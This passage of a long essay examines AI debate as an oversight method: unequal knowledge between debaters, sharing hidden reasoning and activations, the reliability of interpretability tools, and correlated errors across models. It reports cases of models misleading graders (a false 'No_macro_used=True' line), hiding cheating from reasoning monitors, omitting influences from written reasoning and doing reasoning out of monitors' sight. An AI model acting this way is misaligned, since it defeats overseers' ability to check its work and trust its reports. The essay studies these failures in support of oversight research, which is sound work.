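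However, GPT-5 tended to rate a model's arguments against its own belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence than its arguments for that belief. GPT-5 compared the two arguments on each question without knowing which one matched the model's belief. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending something one doesn't believe may take more elaborate work, as lying does for people, but they are unsure whether the comparison holds for AI.

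So the assigned side does seem to affect how much evidence a model offers. Two copies with the same weights may differ because one has to argue against what the model believes. This could hurt or help the honest debater, depending on whether that belief is true. If the model wrongly believes that the pump is in stock, the honest debater is the copy that has to argue against its own belief.

Letting the debaters choose their sides, as in the 2018 game, has a different problem, because both copies may pick the answer they expect the judge to prefer. Neither would then have an obvious reason to mention the facts against it. Carro and colleagues described the judge to the models as someone likely to disagree with their beliefs, then asked which side they wanted to defend. The models often switched sides to match the judge, but they rarely abandoned their beliefs without such a description.

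### Telling a skill gap from a knowledge gap

A debater can lose because it lacked a fact or because it failed to use one, and we can't tell which from the loss alone. Kenton and colleagues ran an extra experiment that comes close to separating the two. They kept Alice fixed and trained only Bob, this time using the correct answers. Bob earned his reward in one version by correctly saying whether Alice's solution was right, and in the other by getting the judge to reach the right verdict.

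Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including on new problems, but learned to convince the judge only slowly. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, and Kenton and colleagues don't know whether the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy to learn from. Still, the model evidently learned to recognise wrong answers faster than it learned to convince someone else they were wrong. This gap was in skill, so giving Bob a new document wouldn't have helped.

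The mathematics, programming and puzzle experiments show only skill gaps, because the solver and critic had the same weights and the same task. Khan and colleagues' matches also show only skill gaps, as far as the story's contents are concerned. The contests between o3 and the other models may have involved a difference in knowledge, but Carro and colleagues didn't measure it. None of these researchers withheld a decisive fact from one debater, so their results can't show whether debate would still work with a knowledge gap, or that such a gap caused the failures they observed.

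After a debate, organisers could privately ask the losing debater whether the pump is in stock. If it answers correctly, it had the fact and used it badly. If it doesn't, they could give the memo to a fresh copy of the debater and rerun the debate. A win would suggest that the original debater lacked the fact, and another loss would suggest that the debater can't use the memo.

When debaters do their own research, a skill gap can turn into a knowledge gap. A critic that can win by writing at length, as Bob did without a word limit, has little reason to learn to search a company's files. It may have the same access as its opponent but never open the stock report, and so start the debate missing a fact because of what training rewarded.

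## Giving each debater access to the other's reasoning and activations

If one debater knows something the other doesn't, the most direct fix is to give each debater access to the other's reasoning. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested giving each debater the other's activations (the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text) from earlier turns of the debate. This would, in effect, make the two debaters one agent competing against itself.

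Irving and colleagues wanted shared activations to help debaters with limited computing power play better. They note that sharing them makes no difference in theory to debaters with unlimited computing power, who could already work out anything the opponent might think. But that is true only if both debaters start with the same information, so unequally informed debaters might gain more from shared activations than the debaters Irving and colleagues had in mind.

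### Why the activations must be fixed

Networks learn through backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the outcome and adjusts the weights accordingly. Suppose Alice's activations *a* feed into Bob's network and influence his reply *b*. Alice's reward R then depends on her weights θ in two ways, through her statement *s* and through what her thoughts do to Bob:

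dR/dθ = (∂R/∂s)(∂s/∂θ) + (∂R/∂b)(∂b/∂a)(∂a/∂θ)

If training used the last term, Alice would learn to think whatever makes Bob argue badly. Irving and colleagues therefore treat activations from earlier turns as constants, which removes that term. Bob can still read Alice's activations, but training can't adjust them to exploit him.

This blocks only the direct route, because reinforcement learning also works by trial and error. If one of Alice's habits of thought happens to confuse Bob and she wins more often as a result, training may strengthen the habit without ever calculating that term. The risk is probably greater for hidden reasoning that a model writes out, because training directly rewards whatever text came before a win.

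Access also helps a liar, who can read that the honest debater has no stock figures and so knows that a lie about stock is safe. If the honest debater has another turn, it can read this plan then. But the debaters see only earlier activations, so the opponent can't read the thoughts behind the last statement in time to answer it.

### Discovering a lie without being able to refute it

Irving and colleagues expect shared activations to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". That qualification matters a great deal for private facts, because a debater may discover a lie about one and still be unable to refute it.

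Suppose the dishonest debater in the warehouse example learned about the missing pump by phone. The manager said no pumps would arrive until April, and nobody recorded the call. The debater tells the judge the order is on schedule. The honest debater reads its opponent's activations perfectly, so it learns what the manager said and knows the claim is a lie. Both debaters now know the same things.

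The honest debater reports all this to the judge, and its opponent denies that the manager said anything like that. The judge can't read activations and has no recording, so it can't tell which debater is telling the truth. A dishonest debater could also invent a phone call and accuse an honest opponent of hiding it, so the judge has little reason to believe such accusations.

The outcome changes if the information came from a memo in the company's files, because the honest debater then knows which document to ask for and the judge can read it. Access to the opponent's thoughts is most useful when it leads to evidence the judge can check.

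Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic describe a real example in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A model, Claude Mythos Preview, was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. A tool that translates activations into text indicated that the model was thinking about whoever would grade the task and meant the line to mislead them, though it wrote none of this down. An opponent with the translation would know to look for a macro and could easily refute the claim by pointing to it in the script.

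If a debater lies using an obfuscated argument, an opponent with access to its reasoning and activations can also see that the lie is deliberate but still be unable to show the judge where the argument goes wrong.

### Activations as evidence

The judge could also look at the activations, using a tool that translates them into text. The organisers would have to record the activations and run the tool themselves, because a debater could invent a translation. They would also need to know how often the tool wrongly reports a lie.

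Suppose a tool flags 80% of deliberate lies and 5% of honest statements. If half of the disputed statements are lies, a flagged statement has a 94% chance of being a lie. If only one in twenty is a lie, the chance is 46%. These figures assume that nobody searches through many readings for a convenient one. A debate produces thousands of tokens, and if each reading has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 50 readings give about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, and 500 make one almost certain. The judge should therefore decide in advance which tokens to read, or require the same result at several tokens.

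An accurate translation of a debater's activations can still mislead a judge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translations of its activations referred to deception, which an opponent could easily quote to a judge as proof of lying. But these references appeared only at the answer, not before it, and the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. It had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on its own answer. A separate method that traces which internal features contribute to an output supported this account.

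A stronger test is to change the supposed thought and see whether the behaviour changes. In another experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited translations of its activations to describe a penalty for even numbers, converted the edited text back into activations, and inserted the change into the model. Odd answers became much more common. This is fairly good evidence that the translation had captured something that drove the answer, though a similar edit to a rhyme the model was planning worked only about half the time.

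A judge could ask for the same test on a copy of the dishonest debater. If removing the apparent belief that the pump is missing makes the copy discuss stock levels freely, the accusation becomes much more credible. Even then, the test would show only what the debater believes, and the manager may have been wrong about April.

### Reading the hidden reasoning instead

A simpler method is to copy each debater's hidden reasoning into the other's context, which needs no translation tool. This makes some lies easier to refute. If the dishonest debater wrote "the manager said April, so avoid the subject" before speaking, the honest debater can quote that sentence, and software can confirm that the opponent wrote it. The judge still can't verify the phone call but has a written admission.

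Unfortunately, models' written reasoning often omits what influenced them. Researchers usually test this by putting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning of a model that follows the hint mentions using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. A dishonest debater could base its strategy on the phone call and never write about it.

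Written reasoning is more reliable when a model needs it to complete a task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence for this, along with evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A debater comparing forty part numbers with an order form would probably have to write down some of its reasoning, which its opponent could read. But a debater can leave out a single fact it knows without writing out any reasoning.

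Results also depend on the model. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier tests and reports that models trained to reason are substantially more faithful than comparable models without that training, although that comparison covered only one kind of hint. It adds that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors, and that this problem varies sharply between model families.

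Newer models need to write down less of their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without any written working in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The hardest problems it solved would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest solved by the models tested before it. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute doesn't know how often models omit such content without being instructed to. The underlying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

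### When the opponent reads it during training

Those tests mostly examined reasoning that nobody was using to penalise the model. In debate training, a debater would lose whenever its opponent found a lie in its reasoning and convinced the judge. It could avoid these losses by not lying, or by continuing to lie but leaving the lie out of its written reasoning.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, found the second outcome in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, and another model read its reasoning for signs of cheating. Penalising the model for those signs helped at first. With more training, it learned to hide its intentions in its reasoning but kept cheating at a significant rate.

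Their experiment wasn't a debate, but an opponent who wins by finding incriminating sentences would apply much the same pressure. A debater could also start treating its reasoning as another speech, written to influence the opponent. For example, it might write that it has checked the stock report and found plenty of pumps, to make the honest debater stop looking.

One partial answer is to train for faithfulness separately. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more consistent with themselves, describes a test for this. A model names the factor that decided its answer. Researchers then change that factor in the prompt and can reward the model if its new answer fits the explanation. For example, the dishonest debater might name the excellent delivery record as its reason for promising 1 March. If it argues the same way after the researchers change the record to a poor one,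 the record wasn't its real reason.

Organisers could instead keep the reasoning private in training and share it only in occasional test debates that don't affect any weights. This would protect the reasoning's value as evidence, but the debaters would still train without equal knowledge.

### How well can tools read activations?

Debaters that are copies of the same model share the same internal code, but they may still need each other's activations translated, because a model can't necessarily read even its own activations when they arrive as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inserted activations in place of an ordinary word in the input to a copy of the model that had no extra training, and its descriptions of them were nonsense. They first had to train the copy on summaries of the text that the activations came from.

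The method in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* trains two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The paper explains that reconstruction is a substitute for checking the descriptions' accuracy directly, because nobody knows what thoughts an activation encodes. The trained pairs recovered about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

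The descriptions contain many false details, and the rate of false claims about the input text stayed roughly flat during training. When given a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred over several tokens. In a debate, "the opponent is worried about stock" would therefore be more trustworthy than "the opponent knows that part 31 is missing", although the honest debater needs the more specific claim to find the right document.

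Claims about what a model believes are even harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their tool could detect a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested. They varied how realistic the tests were, and the readings generally moved in the expected direction. But the readings aren't calibrated, so a result of 20% doesn't mean that the model suspected a test 20% of the time. In one test, the tool found less suspicion than the model had expressed in writing, apparently because the tool read only 50 tokens of a response several thousand tokens long.

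Other tools, such as the one introduced in *LatentQA*, answer questions about a model's activations. A debater could use one to check whether its opponent has any information about pumps. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar tools, simply rewording a question changed their scores by up to 10 percentage points, and the tools sometimes gave confident but invented answers. Leading questions make this worse, because a tool can make up a plausible story about whatever the question mentions.

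Narrower tools may be more dependable. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to earn reward, and describes probes that detect it. Such a probe might alert an honest debater to a lie, but it wouldn't reveal the fact that only the lying debater knows.

Researchers have also scaled back the goal of explaining networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's move away from that goal, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic. Lindsey argues that reading activations is becoming more urgent because models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text,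 but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These tools would face harder conditions in debate than in monitoring, because one debater would be training to win against an opponent who uses them.

### Which knowledge gaps would close

Access to the opponent's reasoning and activations should help most with differences that arise by chance between two runs, because it gives the honest debater something like a second attempt at finding the flaw. It would help less if the dishonest debater avoids thinking about weaknesses in its own case.

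This access also reveals private context, but only the parts that the opponent is thinking about and the other debater can decode. Copying every document into a shared record is simpler and more complete. Access to the opponent's thoughts helps when there is no document to copy, as with the phone call, and it can expose an intention to mislead, which a shared record can't.

A fact that neither debater can prove stays unproven even if both know it. Access to activations can also fail to reveal a fact stored in the weights. If neither debater's run activates the fact, it may leave no readable trace, and interpretability tools can miss traces that do exist. In an audit of a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive, a tool that read a layer just before the middle of the network uncovered the motive, while tools that read a later layer found specific biases that resulted from the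 motive but not the motive.

Sharing activations is harder when the debaters were trained separately, because they don't represent information in the same way. The activations that represent a missing pump in one model may mean nothing in another. Organisers would need a translator for each model and access to its internals, and a company that rents a critic from another developer may not have that access. Written reasoning is at least in a language both debaters can read.

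Nobody appears to have tested any of this in a debate. Kenton and colleagues kept each side's chain of thought private in their 2026 training runs. The debaters in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) could read all speeches from earlier rounds, but the "information symmetry" that the design aimed for covered only those speeches.

In a first experiment, researchers could give the dishonest debater a page that the honest debater lacks, then compare ordinary debates with ones where the honest debater can read its opponent's hidden reasoning or translated activations. They would ask the honest debater privately whether its opponent was lying and compare the answer with the judge's verdict. This would show how often the honest debater recognises a lie but fails to convince the judge. They would need to repeat the comparison after training the debaters under each condition, because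 a dishonest debater's reasoning may reveal much less once that debater has learned that its opponent can read it.

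## When identical knowledge is the problem: shared blind spots and the value of difference

Giving both debaters the same knowledge means neither has private facts, but it also gives them the same mistakes. If both believe something false, neither will contest it.

Suppose both debaters in the warehouse example have read the memo, which says that part 31 is out of stock. Both learned in training that this manufacturer's part 31 is a gasket, but it is the pump. The debater arguing for delivery says, and believes, that nothing in the memo affects the order. Its opponent agrees, and the judge takes the agreement as a sign that the claim is true. Letting the debaters read each other's reasoning wouldn't help, because neither is hiding anything. A parts catalogue would correct the mistake, but neither debater has a reason to check one.

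### How often two models accept the same falsehood

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this risk. If one model accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the other accepts p₂, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims:

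| Correlation ρ | Both accept a false claim | Share of one model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 10.0% | 0% |

Two copies with the same documents are near the bottom row, differing only through random sampling. The middle rows use averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured on 15 open models, using simple classifiers applied to each model's activations. The average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family, such as two sizes of Llama, and 0.26 between models from different families.

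Using models from different families is therefore a modest improvement, equal to lowering both error rates from 10% to 8%. In the actual tests, models from the same family accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, and models from different families did so 8.9% of the time. With another type of classifier, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so different families did slightly worse. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair matters much more than whether the models share a family.

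### Better models make more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike models' mistakes are with a score called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. CAPA therefore subtracts the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If the models were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Independent models score 0. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability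 a model assigns to every option, not only its top choice.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

The judge can share the blind spot too. Across nine AI judges, Goel and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.84 between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The researchers also trained strong models on weaker models' labels, and found larger gains where the two models' errors differed more. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35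 after allowing for the gap in accuracy. They caution that these results don't prove cause and effect.

Models from different developers can still share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one model from Google and one from the company Writer that have no publicly stated connection, yet gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation is a rough estimate because each model made only about 30 errors in 400 comparisons, but the low end of its 95% interval is still 0.42.

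Adding models doesn't remove errors that they all share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about what a text implies. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses β for the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong. A system that has to choose one of the models' answers, which for Chen includes debate, can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. For 67 models on a set of mathematics problems, β was 5.2%, more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models predicted. A debate could beat this limit only if the arguments led somebody to an answer that none of the models had given at the start.

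### Young's theorem

In *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, Young (2026) uses geometry to work out how much a different model can add if similar models share blind spots.

Young represents every possible answer as a point in a high-dimensional space. Each AI model can produce only the answers in its own subspace, which can be pictured as a flat sheet inside a room. Models with the same knowledge share a sheet, while models with different knowledge have sheets that meet at an angle. The judge's standard, K, is a direction in the room, and an answer scores higher the further it lies in that direction.

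Draw the judge's direction as an arrow of length 1. Model A's best score alone, K_A, is the length of the shadow that the arrow casts on A's sheet. The quantity η (eta) is the length of the part of the arrow that A's sheet misses and B's sheet adds. These two lengths are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem the best score from pooling both models' knowledge is √(K_A² + η²). If A is the model that scores better alone, the gain from debate is

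√(K_A² + η²) − K_A

Suppose K_A is 0.8. If η is 0.1, the pooled score is √0.65, or about 0.806, and the gain is only 0.006. If η is 0.6, the pooled score is exactly 1 and the gain is 0.2. So six times as much new knowledge produces about 32 times the gain. (With K_A at 0.8, η can't be larger than 0.6, because no score can exceed 1.)

When η is small compared with K_A, the gain is roughly η²/(2K_A), and a slightly different second model is hardly worth adding. When η is much larger than K_A, the gain is close to η itself. Young calls the change between the two a phase transition, although the formula describes a smooth curve.

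If the two models' subspaces coincide, η and the gain from debate are both 0. Young's corollary is that debate between models with identical knowledge does no better than RLAIF, which has no opponent. On this view, using the same weights for both debaters, as Irving and colleagues recommended, removes debate's advantage. Young says this happens when models share training data, but the proof requires identical subspaces, and Young accepts that random differences between training runs can make models differ.

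Young distinguishes three situations. With shared knowledge, both models can reach the best answer and debate adds nothing. With one-sided knowledge, only one debater knows the better answer. With compositional knowledge, the best answer requires knowledge from both debaters. For example, one debater might know that the pump is missing while the other knows of a second supplier that has one in stock.

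Compositional knowledge is useful only if the debaters combine it. In a small game that Young analyses, each debater either contributes to a joint answer or argues for its own position. The answer scores R if both contribute, P if neither does, and less than P if only one does. Both debaters receive the score, and a debater that argues for its own position also gets a bonus, λ. They combine their knowledge only if λ is below R − P.

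With R = 1 and P = 0.7, the threshold is 0.3. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 and the answer would score 0.2 if only one debater contributed. If the first debater contributed, the second would too, since it would get 1 instead of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. But the first gets 1 by contributing and 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 by arguing for its own position. So neither contributes, and the answer scores 0.7.

### Where the theorem falls short

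Young assumes that the judge scores every answer perfectly and that the debate can draw on anything either model knows, and accepts that the result is therefore an upper limit on debate's value. A perfect judge can't be fooled, so the formula doesn't account for lying. It measures how good an answer based on both models' knowledge could be, but not whether one debater would expose the other's false claims, which was the original reason for having an opponent.

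A group doesn't necessarily choose the right answer when one of its members knows it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A debate might do better than a vote, but Young's formula assumes it would reach the full 98.4%.

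The theorem's example of one-sided knowledge in fact gives each model knowledge the other lacks. The models share one direction, A alone has a second, and B alone has a third. The judge's direction lies midway between the two private ones, so each model scores 0.71 alone and they score 1 together.

A truly one-sided case can't produce a gain, because Young measures the gain against the better model's score alone. If one model already knows the best answer, pooling can't improve on it. By this measure, a debate in which only one side has read the warehouse memo adds nothing, since the judge could ask the debater who has read it. But people run debates because they don't know which debater to trust.

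Young also works out a symmetrical case, in which the judge's direction is equally close to both models' knowledge and θ is the angle between their subspaces. Here η is proportional to tan(θ/2), which rises only to 1 as θ approaches a right angle, so Young's claim that the gain grows without bound can't be correct. At a right angle, η equals K_A and the gain is √2 − 1, or about 41% of what either model scores alone. At ten degrees, the gain is about 0.4%.

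Outside the symmetrical case, nearly identical models can appear to gain a great deal from debate. Suppose two models' subspaces are single lines two degrees apart, and the judge's direction lies in the same plane, at right angles to the line midway between them. Each model alone scores about 0.017, but together the two lines span the plane, so the pooled score is 1. Under the formula, a debate can turn any difference between the models, however small, into a perfect score. Real debaters couldn't do this, so a small angle between two models isn't enough to determine how useful their debate would be.

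The threshold for rivalry doesn't apply directly to debate either. Both players in Young's game benefit when the joint answer is good. Debaters in a zero-sum debate have no common payoff, so each shares a fact only if it helps it win. An honest debater who produces the warehouse memo does so because of the rivalry. Young's result is more relevant to questions where two debaters would have to build an answer together, and for those questions it is a good reason to doubt that debate is the right method.

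### Why copies can still help a fallible judge

In Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat RLAIF even though the solver and the critic shared their weights. Despite the apparent contradiction, both this result and Young's corollary can hold, because Young compares the best answers available under a perfect judge, whereas the experiment compared what a model learns to write for a judge that makes mistakes.

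Suppose a model can answer a problem with either a correct solution or a confident bluff:

| Judge | Accepts the correct solution | Accepts the bluff | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallible, no critic | 90% | 95% | Bluffing |
| Fallible, with a critic | 85% | 60% | Solving |
| Perfect, with or without a critic | 100% | 0% | Solving |

In these invented figures, the critic only makes bluffing less rewarding than solving, without giving the model any new knowledge. The bottom row is Young's setting, where a critic with the same knowledge is redundant.

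In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training with either debate or RLAIF overrode the instruction, and peak accuracy returned to about its usual level for each method. So the model could already solve the problems, and the rewards determined whether it did. The judge's verdicts again remained more reliable under debate than under RLAIF.

Sharing weights can't help the solver, the critic and the judge catch an error that all three make. Shared blind spots may partly explain why debate fell short of training with the answer key, but Kenton and colleagues don't know why accuracy levelled off where it did.

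### What a different model adds, and what it can hide

Replacing one copy with a different model can expose errors that the two copies share, but each debater will then have learned facts that the other has not. Suppose 100 false claims might come up in a company's debates. Model X detects 90 of them and model Y detects 80. Six go undetected by both models.

| Debaters | False claims the honest debater can't refute | Of these, claims the dishonest debater knows are false |
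|---|---|---|
| X against X | 10 | 0 |
| X honest, Y dishonest | 10 | 4 |
| Y honest, X dishonest | 20 | 14 |

When X debates its copy, ten false claims can pass, but only as honest mistakes. When Y is the honest debater, X can tell 14 lies that Y can't refute. X may not know which lies these are, since it is harder to guess what a different model has learned than what a copy has. Still, mixing the models makes this debate worse.

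Running the debate twice, with the models swapping sides, recovers the benefit. Each model is then the honest debater once, so only the six claims that fool both can pass in both debates. This works if the judge can check a refutation and lets it outweigh a debate in which nobody raised it. If the judge can't check, they may reach two conflicting verdicts without knowing which model is better informed. The economic models of unequal advocates offer little help then.

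The evidence for using a different model is strongest for critics. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models as solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems. They measured how much more accurate the accepted solutions were than the solver's answers overall. If a model solves 60% of the problems and 75% of the solutions a checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Checkers from other families generally gave the largest gains, and models checking their own work gave the smallest. Stronger models were more likely to accept a wrong solution if they or a model from their own family had written it.

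Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from variety. A lightweight Gemini model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

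So a critic needs to be both different and good. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open models, but the small models were right only 66% of the time on average. A majority vote of six frontier models and five small ones was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. This fits Elasky and colleagues' conclusion that a critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

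Organisers can look for useful differences between models before a debate. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts and measured how much structure they shared by testing how well pairs of answers compressed together. Models whose answers shared less structure were less likely to pick the same wrong answer on ten unrelated sets of questions. Differences in what the answers meant didn't predict this. The association was modest (−0.22), but when groups of five models were chosen for sharing less structure, their majority votes were wrong about a tenth less often than those of equally capable groups.

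Experiments with mixed debaters are less encouraging, and most of them test cooperative discussion. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, had three models discuss hard mathematics problems and revise their answers:

| Group | Revisions that ended in a wrong answer | Honest models' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 42% |
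| Two copies and an honest gpt-oss-120b | 35% | 71% |
| Two copies and a gpt-oss-120b told to push a wrong answer | 90% | 22% |

The first column covers the first round of revisions. The different model, gpt-oss-120b, was very helpful when honest and very harmful when not, though it may simply be better at mathematics. Nilayam and colleagues calculate that adding such a model reduces harmful revisions on average unless it is very likely to be hostile. This reasoning doesn't apply to debates with assigned sides, because they always include a dishonest debater.

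Another test comes closer to such debates because one copy of Llama was already pushing wrong answers. Nilayam and colleagues looked at problems that both honest models had answered correctly at the start. When both were also copies of Llama, at least one ended with a wrong answer on 31% of these problems, compared with only 6% when one of the two was gpt-oss-120b. An honest debater from another model family may therefore be harder to mislead than a copy of the liar.

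Other experiments found little or no benefit. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 230 mixed teams of small models. Debate did no better than a majority vote among the same number of samples from the same models, and the members' strength explained the results better than their variety. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed teams of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters mostly failed to beat the best team of identical models. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one mixed team of that size lost 14.0 percentage points of accuracy on hard knowledge questions by debating, and 10.8 when its members corrected themselves alone. These models had no judge to persuade and often gave up correct answers to agree with each other. A debater rewarded for winning has much less reason to do that.

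Mixing models is most likely to help when the answer depends on knowledge from training, both models are about equally capable, and tests on similar questions show that they fail on different ones. The judge also needs to be able to check what they say. Mixing might well help with the mistake about part 31, because a model that had learned the right part number could point to the page in the catalogue. If the problem is that one debater hasn't read a new memo, a different model is no more likely than a copy to know what it says, and it is easier to give both debaters the memo.

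Organisers could also keep two copies of one model as the debaters and have a different model challenge claims that both accept, rewarding it only for errors the judge can confirm. This challenger could then expose the mistake about part 31 without giving either debater a private fact to exploit.
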